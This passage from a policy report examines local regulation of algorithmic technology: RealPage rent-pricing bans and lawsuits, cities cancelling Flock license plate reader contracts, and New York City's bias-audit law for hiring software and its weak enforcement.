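Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the key provision on September 29, 2026, while the case continues. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she held that rent recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, and that the ban probably fails intermediate scrutiny. RealPage won the injunction without persuading her to apply strict scrutiny. Caproni called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that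 she found the company only "marginally" likely to prevail.

New York asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage had opposed the request by late October, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The decision doesn't bind courts in other states, so the city bans are still in force. A ban limited to confidential data is also probably easier to defend under intermediate scrutiny, because it targets conduct closer to what antitrust law already forbids. Devlin thinks other laws that restrict pricing recommendations, such as New York's One Fair Price Act, are at greater risk.

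New York did better with a disclosure law. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses that use customers' personal data to set prices to tell those customers: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation (NRF), a trade group, sued on free-speech grounds. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. In its appeal, NRF (2026) argues that the judge was wrong to apply *Zauderer* review. If the dismissal stands, legislators who want to regulate pricing software will have a stronger legal position if they require a notice than if they ban a recommendation.

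### The federal settlement and the redesign

On November 24, 2025, six days after Berkeley's council voted for the narrower text, the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company admitted no liability. Wilson Sonsini's summary lists the main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a recommendation.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
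- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or pushed competing users toward the same prices.
- A monitor appointed by the court checks that the company complies.

The settlement treats training and calculation differently because they pose different risks. In an earlier proposed judgment in the same case, the Justice Department (2025) defined "runtime operation" as anything the product does while it runs, including generating a rent, and excluded training. A model trained on last year's leases may learn that demand usually falls in winter. If the software can also look up the rents on leases signed yesterday in the building across the street, it can help two landlords move their rents together.

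The terms of RealPage's federal settlement are stricter than Berkeley's. The city's final ordinance allows training on confidential data of any age and places no restrictions on data that are at least 90 days old. A version of RealPage's software that met the federal terms would probably be legal in Berkeley too. Berkeley's ban still matters because it covers other vendors, which the federal settlement doesn't bind, and because it lets tenants sue.

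Morgan Lewis reported in August 2026 that several software companies had removed competitors' nonpublic data from their recommendations or restricted its use. City bans are unlikely to be the main cause. RealPage faced a federal suit, claims by several states and a class action, all of which threatened its business across the country. It changed its software everywhere, whereas Clearview had made concessions one state at a time. But the redesigned software still recommends rents and can use public listings.

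The redesign doesn't help RealPage under New York's law, which makes no clear exception for public data. That gave the company a strong reason to settle with Berkeley and the Justice Department but keep fighting New York. There is little sign of relocation, and RealPage could hardly move its New York sales to Texas, since each recommendation concerns an apartment in a particular place.

The federal deal didn't end the states' cases. RealPage argued that the deal made the states' antitrust claims moot, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states urged a North Carolina court to reject the argument. In July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of Washington, D.C., Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State could still seek fines and court orders, but could not recover money for their residents because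 renters had already settled those claims (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court approved the renters' settlements in October 2026. The class actions had named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators.

### Tenants and cities go to court

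The local bans produced their first wave of lawsuits in the summer of 2026. Morgan Lewis describes six cases in four cities, in which tenants sued the landlords Greystar (San Francisco and Philadelphia), UDR (San Diego and Seattle), Essex (Seattle), and Willow Bridge (Philadelphia). Both Seattle cases and one in Philadelphia also name RealPage, and the Essex case also names Yardi.

The tenants' lawyers are reusing evidence from the federal litigation, including public admissions about which landlords used the software. They don't need to prove a conspiracy, and they can claim fixed penalties without calculating how much extra each tenant paid. The redesign does not protect landlords from these suits if they used the old software after a local ban took effect. A San Francisco landlord who kept using it for a year could face 12 violations per apartment.

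Landlords have several defenses. A subscription to RealPage does not prove that a particular building used the forbidden data or for how many months, so each case may depend on records of when someone switched a feature off. Morgan Lewis also suggests that landlords challenge the ordinances by arguing that a city lacked the power to pass one or that its penalties are excessive. Whether a city had that power will depend on its state's home rule law.

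Providence has brought the only enforcement case by a city on Morgan Lewis' list. The city accuses Audubon Capital Partners of using a "dynamic pricing system" to coordinate rents at a building called 95 Lofts. The case is in municipal court, where the daily penalty is modest, but it shows that at least one city is willing to enforce its ban itself and not just leave enforcement to tenants.

### What the software did to rents

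The most quoted estimate, from the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, is that pricing algorithms cost American renters at least $3.8 billion in 2023. TechEquity's letter to Berkeley cites this estimate and the council's average for the San Francisco area, $62 a month. At $62 a month per apartment, a landlord with 100 apartments would have collected $37,200 extra in six months, about a sixteenth of Berkeley's $600,000 maximum penalty. The renters' settlements of nearly $360 million are less than a tenth of the estimated cost for 2023 alone.

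TechEquity cited the estimate while lobbying for the ban, and RealPage has called the accusations against its software "misinformation". Such an estimate has to separate the software's effect from other causes of high rent, because landlords who buy pricing software tend to own large, newer buildings in growing cities, where rents might have risen quickly without it.

Berkeley's evidence was weaker. The original ordinance attributed "double-digit rent increases" to the software and cited a 19 percent rise in median East Bay rents over nine years. That is about 2 percent a year, slower than general inflation, and the figure covers all landlords, including those who never used the software. The council removed the claim in November 2025.

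The bans' effect on rents will be hard to measure. Vendors changed their software nationwide while many of the bans were taking effect, so a difference-in-differences comparison of cities with and without a ban could find no effect even if pooling confidential data had raised rents everywhere. Comparing buildings that used the software with similar buildings that never did would avoid this problem, but it would mostly measure the effect of the redesign rather than of any one city's ban.

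## Cities cancelling Flock license plate readers

Most of the local governments that turned against license plate readers in 2025 and 2026 stopped buying from one vendor, Flock Safety of Atlanta. They did not ban the technology itself, as laws against landlords' use of rent-setting software do. By late October 2026, about 280 cities, towns and counties had cancelled a Flock contract or let one expire, roughly 200 of them since the start of August. By comparison, bans on police face recognition reached about 20 places in two years and then hardly spread.

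### What the cameras record

A license plate reader photographs the back of each car that passes it. Software turns the plate into text and stores it with the time and place. According to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, many readers, including Flock's, also use AI to record the car's make, model and color.

These labels let users search without a plate number. Suppose a witness to a hit-and-run saw only a red pickup. An officer could search for red pickups that passed nearby cameras in that hour, pick out the right one from the photos, and then search for its plate to see where else it had been. TechSpot (2026) reports that Flock's customers can also search images by keyword and look for people.

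Police can also get an alert when a car on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles goes by. The software can check each plate against the list as the car passes, so alerts don't require stored images. Searching for a car's past movements works only if the system has kept images of everyone. A commuter who passes one camera twice each working day would appear in about 43 stored images under a 30-day retention limit and 10 under a seven-day limit.

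Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) cites a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, puts the traffic they record at more than 20 billion vehicles a month. Together, these figures imply about 5,500 vehicles per camera per day.

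Flock's customers can search images from other participating communities. A city that joins this network lets officers elsewhere search records of its residents' driving, but its rules do not bind those officers. In May 2026, police in Dayton, Ohio, found that outside agencies had made more than 7,000 immigration-related searches of the city's data, against city policy. Fortune (2026) describes city workers covering the cameras with black trash bags. The small town of Bridgewater, Virginia, cancelled its Flock contract after news reports that officers across the country had searched its data millions of times.

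Each cancellation also gives the remaining customers less reason to stay, because the network has fewer cameras for them to search. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced in October that the city would not renew its contract, and called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had dropped it. But a city may not get rid of the cameras by cancelling its own contract. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled in August, and other municipalities still have cameras inside the city limits.

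### Why cities cancelled

The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm suing over warrantless police use of the cameras, keeps a database of cancellations since January 2025 with a short reason for each. Only 21 date from 2025, and many of those followed discoveries about who had access to the data.

In August 2025 an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois plate data, according to an oversight board's report to the City of Berkeley (2026). Oak Park and Evanston, two Chicago suburbs, cancelled their Flock contracts after the state's investigation. Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts, but then admitted to a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and paused it (Institute for Justice, *Public Interest Law Firm Responds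 to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access*, 2025).

Flock lost other customers because of its own conduct. In Eugene, Oregon, the company reactivated a camera that the police had ordered it to shut down, and the police learned of it from a community member. Eugene cancelled in December 2025, and neighboring Springfield cancelled the same month in response. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its 16 cameras removed in October 2025. According to the advocacy group Young Americans for Liberty, Flock technicians installed two new ones in November without the city's knowledge, on a work order that the company should have cancelled. Cambridge then ended the contract.

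Flock says each customer has "sole authority" over whom it shares data with. Michigan Public reports that many city officials later learned that they had been sharing data more widely than they knew and that federal agencies had searched it. Both accounts can be true if the settings were hard to understand.

Two other searches widened the opposition by alarming different groups of people. Deputies in Texas used the network to help investigate a woman they suspected of having an abortion, and federal agents used plate readers to identify people at a gun show (ACLU, 2026). In August 2026, a Washington Post investigation found that more than 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers, some for tracking former partners.

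By then the issue had largely stopped following party lines. On August 26, Democratic-leaning Tempe, Arizona, turned off its cameras, and Republican-leaning Cave Creek did the same three hours later. Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse, but its mayor said the risk was too great. Cave Creek's officials concluded they could not protect residents' data once it left the town. The same day, Hawley opened an investigation of Flock, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised a bill against the company.

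Two states with Republican governors then restricted the cameras. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that on August 28 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida's transportation department barred all plate readers from state highways, after Governor Ron DeSantis had criticized them. At least 11 entries in the Institute for Justice's database give one of these state actions as the reason for cancelling. Those governments were responding to the loss of state funding or highway access rather than copying a neighbor.

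Many others seem to have learned from events elsewhere. Officials in Sterling, Illinois, cited misuse around the country, and five agencies around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, announced in a joint statement that they were leaving Flock. Councils that banned police face recognition in 2019 and 2020 had few results to learn from, but by 2026 any council with a Flock contract could read about audits, indictments and lawsuits in places that used the same product.

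Cancelling a contract is also easier than passing a law. In many places a police chief or sheriff cancelled without a vote. Contracts expire, which forces a decision, and some can be ended on short notice, such as 30 days in Manvel, Texas, and 60 days in Midland. Cost also made cancelling easier for some governments. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its contract "easy money to cut".

### San Diego reverses itself

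San Diego has now shut down two camera systems. PANA, an immigrant advocacy group that campaigned against the cameras, reprints a San Diego Union-Tribune account of both in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). About ten years ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would report on traffic and parking. More than a year later, the police realized that 3,000 of the lights had cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. After protests, the system was off by late summer 2020.

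In November 2023 San Diego's city council approved a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, a maker of streetlight cameras, for 500 new cameras paired with Flock's plate-reading software (City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023)). The agreement cost about $2 million a year. The city's surveillance ordinance required the council to review the police department's surveillance tools every year, so opponents could challenge the agreement at a yearly review, before it expired in 2028.

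In the first review, in December 2025, San Diego's council voted 5 to 3 to keep the plate readers, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). Mayor Todd Gloria conceded that a configuration error had briefly let other California agencies search the city's data, but said the city had fixed it and now audited the system weekly (KPBS, 2025). In June 2026 the council's budget chair proposed cutting the contract and restoring library and recreation hours. Five of the nine members objected, and the contract survived. KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026) reports that one of the five, Raul Campillo, asked who wanted to tell the families of murder victims that they would get no justice.

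The ACLU's local affiliate sued San Diego over the cameras in September. On October 13 council member Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for Flock several times, said that families feared the cameras were helping federal immigration agents. McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* that his switch gave opponents a majority. A committee voted to end the contract eight days later, but Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the decision. He had said that month that limiting the readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals".

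On November 12 the public learned that police investigating one of their own officers had used the readers to track him and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said that its policy allowed such searches and that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct cases, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, another supporter, withdrew their backing, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto.

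On November 13, before the council voted, San Diego's mayor said he would not use his veto because Flock and the city's use of the technology "have clearly lost public trust". His statement appears in *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), PANA's reprint of a report by the public broadcaster KPBS. On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end police use of the plate readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to end use of the streetlight cameras, and renewed dozens of other police tools.

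By noon the next day, all officers had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. Flock confirmed on November 20 that it had disconnected its service, and San Diego will remove the cameras by February 1, according to Ludy (2026), *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*.

The tracking case probably affected the margin of the vote more than its outcome. Opponents already had a majority a month earlier because of concerns about immigration enforcement. The scandal made that majority veto-proof and gave the mayor a reason to give way. The department considered the search in the case proper, so better enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented it.

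### Counting the cancellations

Several groups that oppose the cameras count the places that have left Flock, and their totals differ widely.

| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 | Terminated contracts |
| DeFlock | To late August 2026 | About 100 | Cities that turned off cameras, rejected deals or cancelled |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to about the end of August 2026 | 214 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals |
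| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 | Cancelled or expired contracts, but not pauses or changes of vendor |

The Secure Justice and DeFlock counts differ mostly because of dates and definitions. Secure Justice, the group through which Brian Hofer had promoted surveillance ordinances, counts counties, sheriffs and institutions as well as cities (Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*). The DeFlock figure that NPR reported covers cities. DeFlock may also have been slow to add the many cancellations in August.

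The totals are closer when they cover the same period. Secure Justice counted 214 cancellations, 165 in 2026 and 49 in earlier years. Ban Flock Cameras, whose figures Common Dreams reports, counted 82, with 39 in 2026 and 43 in earlier years. For August 2026 alone, Secure Justice counted 90, about four times July's number, and the Institute for Justice's database lists about 85. The Institute's total is slightly too high because it lists Newport, Kentucky, and the city of Newburgh, New York, twice each. The total without duplicates is 282.

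Flock told TechSpot that more than 5,000 communities use its products, and that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered "nonrenewals" by about ten to one. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR that by the end of the year the company would have added seven times as many customers as it had lost.

If Flock has exactly 5,000 customer communities, Secure Justice's count of 165 departures equals 3.3 percent of them, and the Institute's count of 282 equals 5.6 percent. At seven new customers for each of 165 losses, Flock would have added 1,155 customers, for net growth of about 25 percent to reach 5,000. At ten for each loss, it would have added 1,650, for net growth of about 42 percent. Either would have happened in eight months, while Flock was losing more customers than ever before. That is possible, but the company has not published the number of new customers.

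The ratios may also count only some of the losses. Most cancellations in the Institute's database are early terminations, which a company might not call nonrenewals. If only 40 of the 165 were nonrenewals, a ratio of ten to one would mean 400 new cities. Langley also spoke of "customers", which could include businesses.

None of these figures includes the new customers' locations, so the ratios cannot show whether Flock made up its losses near the cities that left. A test like the comparison of matched towns would need the date and place of every new contract. The counts also ignore contract size, so San Diego's 500 cameras and a village's trial each count as one loss.

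### Changing the vendor and keeping the cameras

Some governments that left Flock bought license plate readers from its competitors. Denver and Longmont, Colorado, both signed with new vendors in 2026, Denver with Axon, the company best known for Tasers and police body cameras. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found a handful of such cases around the country. Axon advertises cameras that attach to existing streetlamps and blend in, which may make protests less likely.

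Replacing Flock with another vendor can leave residents with more cameras. The sheriff's office in Douglas County, south of Denver, will start a ten-year contract with Axon in January 2027, worth nearly $23 million. According to Axios' *Flock CEO says DCSO will regret swap*, Axon will replace 50 Flock cameras, add 50 more and supply 24 drones. The office said it had not owned its Flock data. Langley, Flock's CEO, replied that every customer owns its data, but the Los Angeles police also objected to Flock's contract terms on data ownership when they announced in July that they would not renew. The department was still negotiating with Flock in September.

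Denver's residents had complained about data sharing for immigration enforcement. Langley pointed out that Axon works with ICE, and Axon does hold several multimillion-dollar contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told NPR, "You're just replacing one color of camera for another." He opposes plate readers from any company.

Most cities that cancelled Flock don't seem to have switched to another vendor so far, though nobody outside the industry can say how many have. Axon's chief executive told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch, but the company declined to say how much business it had gained. The Institute for Justice's total passed 280 even though it leaves out places that switched vendors. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon cameras when it cancelled, Albany, California, voted against Motorola's, and Tempe said it would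 not look for another vendor. Santa Cruz, California, voted 6 to 1 to leave Flock in January 2026 but kept the option of a replacement (Santa Cruz Local (2026)).

### Flock's concessions and its other buyers

Flock changed its product for all customers in August 2026, the month when cancellations jumped. It cut the default period for keeping images from 30 days to seven and began requiring officers to enter a case code before searching stored data. It also added safeguards for searches and rewrote its terms of use to forbid customers from using the system to stalk or harass people. The ACLU called the changes largely unsatisfying.

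The shorter retention period is the most substantial change, because deleted images cannot appear in searches. But it is only a default, so it may not bind an agency that wants to keep images longer. A case code makes careless or personal searches easier to detect, but an officer can invent one, and an agency with an immigration case has a real one. The new rules would not have stopped most of the searches that angered Dayton.

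The cancellations probably forced these concessions, since no law required them and Flock had kept 30-day data retention as its default until then. Clearview AI changed its service only in states whose laws or courts gave it a reason to. But Flock could not easily limit its changes to unhappy cities, because those cities were alarmed that agencies elsewhere had access to their data.

Flock also sells to private users such as homeowners' associations and retailers, and a city's cancellation does not affect their cameras. If a shopping center shares its images with police, officers in a city without a contract may still be able to follow a car. There is little sign that private buyers have replaced a city's cameras after a vote, but the trackers cover public contracts and would miss such purchases.

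Public agencies provide clearer examples of cameras staying in use after one government cancels. The city of Newburgh cancelled, but the neighboring town of Newburgh, a separate government, still uses Flock. In Texas, a state agency had quietly spent $30 million in car insurance tax revenue on a network of Flock cameras, according to a Texas Tribune report cited by The Record. Both are existing arrangements, not sales Flock won because of a cancellation.

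### The police case for the cameras

Police value plate readers because a car is often the best lead they have. Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. Langley credits them with the safe return of six abducted children in Colorado between September 2025 and February 2026. They also helped police track the suspect in the 2025 shooting at Brown University. San Diego police said in December 2025 that their readers had aided about 600 investigations and led to more than 400 arrests, according to *San Diego Council Keeps License-Plate Reader Network Under Tighter Rules* on the news summary site Particle.news.

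Flock argues that cities that cancel will take longer to solve cases and that some victims will never get justice. Even officials who cancelled often accepted part of this argument. Tempe's mayor, for example, said the cameras had helped officers do their jobs.

These figures don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway. An investigation counts as "aided" whether the camera supplied the only clue or confirmed what a witness had already said. Salida, Colorado, cancelled for lack of results, and the sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, mentioned a low rate of recovered stolen cars. In an audit, an inspector general in Los Angeles alleged that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

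The critics' best argument is the scale of collection. The cameras record 20 billion vehicles a month, or about 240 billion passes a year. Even if all of Flock's million investigations were successful, that is one for every 240,000 passes. Supporters can reply that police cannot know in advance which pass will matter. That is a reason to keep images for a while, but it doesn't settle how long to keep them or who should be able to search them.

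### Cancelling a contract or changing the law

Cancelling a contract ends only one government's deal with one vendor. The council can sign again, and the police can buy a rival product unless the council also forbids it. San Diego, for example, turned off its first streetlight cameras in 2020 and approved new ones with plate readers three years later.

A few cities went further than cancellation. Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers, and El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and required council approval for any new ones. In March 2026, San Jose, California, kept Flock but scaled back parts of the program (KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026)).

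State rules can apply to every vendor and every police force in the state, although their effects differ:

| Restriction | Example | Covers other vendors? | What police can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled contract | Denver | No | Buy similar cameras elsewhere |
| Council approval for new cameras | El Paso | Yes | Ask the council for permission |
| No state money | Texas | Aimed at Flock | Pay with local money |
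| No cameras on state highways | Florida | Yes | Use cameras on other roads |
| Deletion within three minutes | New Hampshire | Yes | Get alerts about wanted cars as they pass |

New Hampshire's rule limits storage of license plate scans to three minutes. The website Breached.company notes that this limit preserves alerts about stolen cars and active warrants but eliminates the record of past movements, which no cancellation does. Flock's new default is seven days, 3,360 times as long. Under New Hampshire's rule, an outside agency would have almost nothing to search, regardless of the camera's maker or sharing settings.

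Investigators often learn which car they want hours or days after a crime, and under the rule the images would be gone by then. The officer looking for the red pickup could get an alert the next time it passed a camera, if he already knew the plate, but he could not search past images for it. A state that accepts the police argument for searches would need a longer retention period, with limits on access such as a warrant requirement. The Institute for Justice is asking federal courts to impose such limits in lawsuits against Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose.

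Laws on sharing plate data also need enforcement. Illinois had one, but Flock let a federal agency search Illinois plate data until a state audit exposed the practice. California sued El Cajon in October 2025, alleging that it had illegally shared data with federal agencies. A city that removes its cameras does not have to rely on others to follow these laws, at least for the images it would have collected.

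## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Unlike the bans on rent-setting software, it does not ban any product. Few employers have published an audit, the agency that enforces the law has found hardly any violations, and no other city or state appears to have adopted the same rule.

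### What employers must do

According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the law covers a tool if it uses AI or statistical modeling to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, issued detailed rules after two rounds of public comment. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes software that only transcribes an interview or converts a résumé to text.

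The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city, through its website, the job posting, mail or email. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

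Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it means one tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year per tool. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

### Working out the impact ratio

The audit must report an impact ratio for each group of applicants, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These rows come from an example in DCWP's rule, in which a tool screens résumés for interviews:

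| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest rate, so their ratio is 1. For Black men, 95/226 divided by 215/412 is 0.806.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 justifies a closer look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure, though it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

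Ratios for small groups are unreliable. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 Native American women, their ratio would have risen from 0.789 to 0.902. The rule therefore lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. These 17 women are 0.7 percent of the example's 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could leave out their ratio, the only one below 0.8 in the example. The published results would still have to include the group's number of applicants and selection rate. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

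For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In DCWP's example of a tool that rates "culture fit", 37.5 percent of white applicants scored above the median, compared with 64.2 percent of Hispanic applicants, for a ratio of 0.58.

Employers that use the same tool can also rely on an audit of their combined data, which may hide a problem at one of them. In a hypothetical case, ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 50 men and 50 women, while the tenth selects 50 men and 30 women, so the tenth employer's ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.60. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, so the tenth employer can publish a ratio of 0.96.

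### How employers can put themselves outside the law

Under DCWP's rule, software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in three situations:

- The employer relies only on the software's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

If a company bases 40 percent of its hiring decision on a software score, 30 percent on an interview and 30 percent on a work sample, the law applies because the score counts the most. If the company lowers the score's weight to 30 percent and raises the interview's to 40 percent, the law no longer applies, as long as the score never overrules the interviewer. The company may well hire the same people with the same software.

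This adjustment doesn't help a company whose software rejects résumés before any person reads them, because the software's output is then the only factor at that stage. But outsiders can't see how an employer weighs its criteria, and the law could protect applicants at one company but not at another that uses the same product. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered".

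### The search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for them from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages but did not apply for jobs. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results reflect professional jobs more than warehouse or restaurant jobs.

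The study found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The 95 percent of employers without an audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, may have decided that their software is not covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. Some may also have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students could not see. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 the law covered, so nobody can calculate what share complied.

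Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, emailed the employers to check the findings, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had missed. Another employer had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

The published audits were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers therefore probably published good results more often than bad ones, which makes the 386 ratios a poor guide to how hiring software performs.

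### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

DCWP relied on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general help line, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

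DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Both reviews covered companies that had already published audits, because DCWP took the names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. These were among the employers most willing to acknowledge the law, so neither count of problems, one or 17, covers employers that published nothing.

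DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training and closer reviews of audits. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It did not promise to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

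### What the city has done since

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* in the same month. It orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees and requires nothing of private employers.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and put DCWP under Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. That April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described early cases over hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees, but none over hiring software. One employment agency was ordered to pay more than $2.2 million in penalties.

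DCWP could probably tighten the definition of a covered tool without a new law, because the test of how much weight a tool's output carries comes from its own rule. It has announced no plan to do so. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs through June 2027, proposes changes on subscriptions, funeral prices and tax preparers, all in the same chapter of city rules as the hiring-tool rule, but none on hiring tools.

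Enforcement may still increase. In a fall 2026 speech, Levine laid out an AI strategy that emphasized existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advises companies to list the hiring tools they use and reports that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research division. Law firms earn money from such advice, so their warnings are weaker evidence than a fine would be.

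### Whether the rule spread

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) cites Local Law 144 as the first law of its kind in the country and an example of what cities can do without Congress. A similar bill introduced in New Jersey in 2022 also required a yearly bias audit but applied it to the sale of hiring software, which would have put the duty on vendors. The bill died when the legislative session ended, and legislators introduced it again in 2024.

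Since January 1, 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law, have required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and have prohibited discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 can satisfy New York City's Local Law 144 by publishing it, but the same figure could become evidence against the employer in Illinois. Illinois doesn't require anyone to calculate the ratio.

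California also applied its discrimination law to automated hiring systems, through rules in force since October 2025 that require employers to keep the related records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of these tools by state regulators. Colorado's AI Act went further than either state's rules, with duties for high-risk systems in several fields besides employment.

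States may have avoided the audit model because of New York City's results, which Consumer Reports presented as lessons for lawmakers elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that states already had discrimination laws and agencies to enforce them, so extending those laws was easier than creating a new kind of audit. It is hard to tell which mattered more without hearings or memos in which legislators discuss Local Law 144.

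### How companies responded

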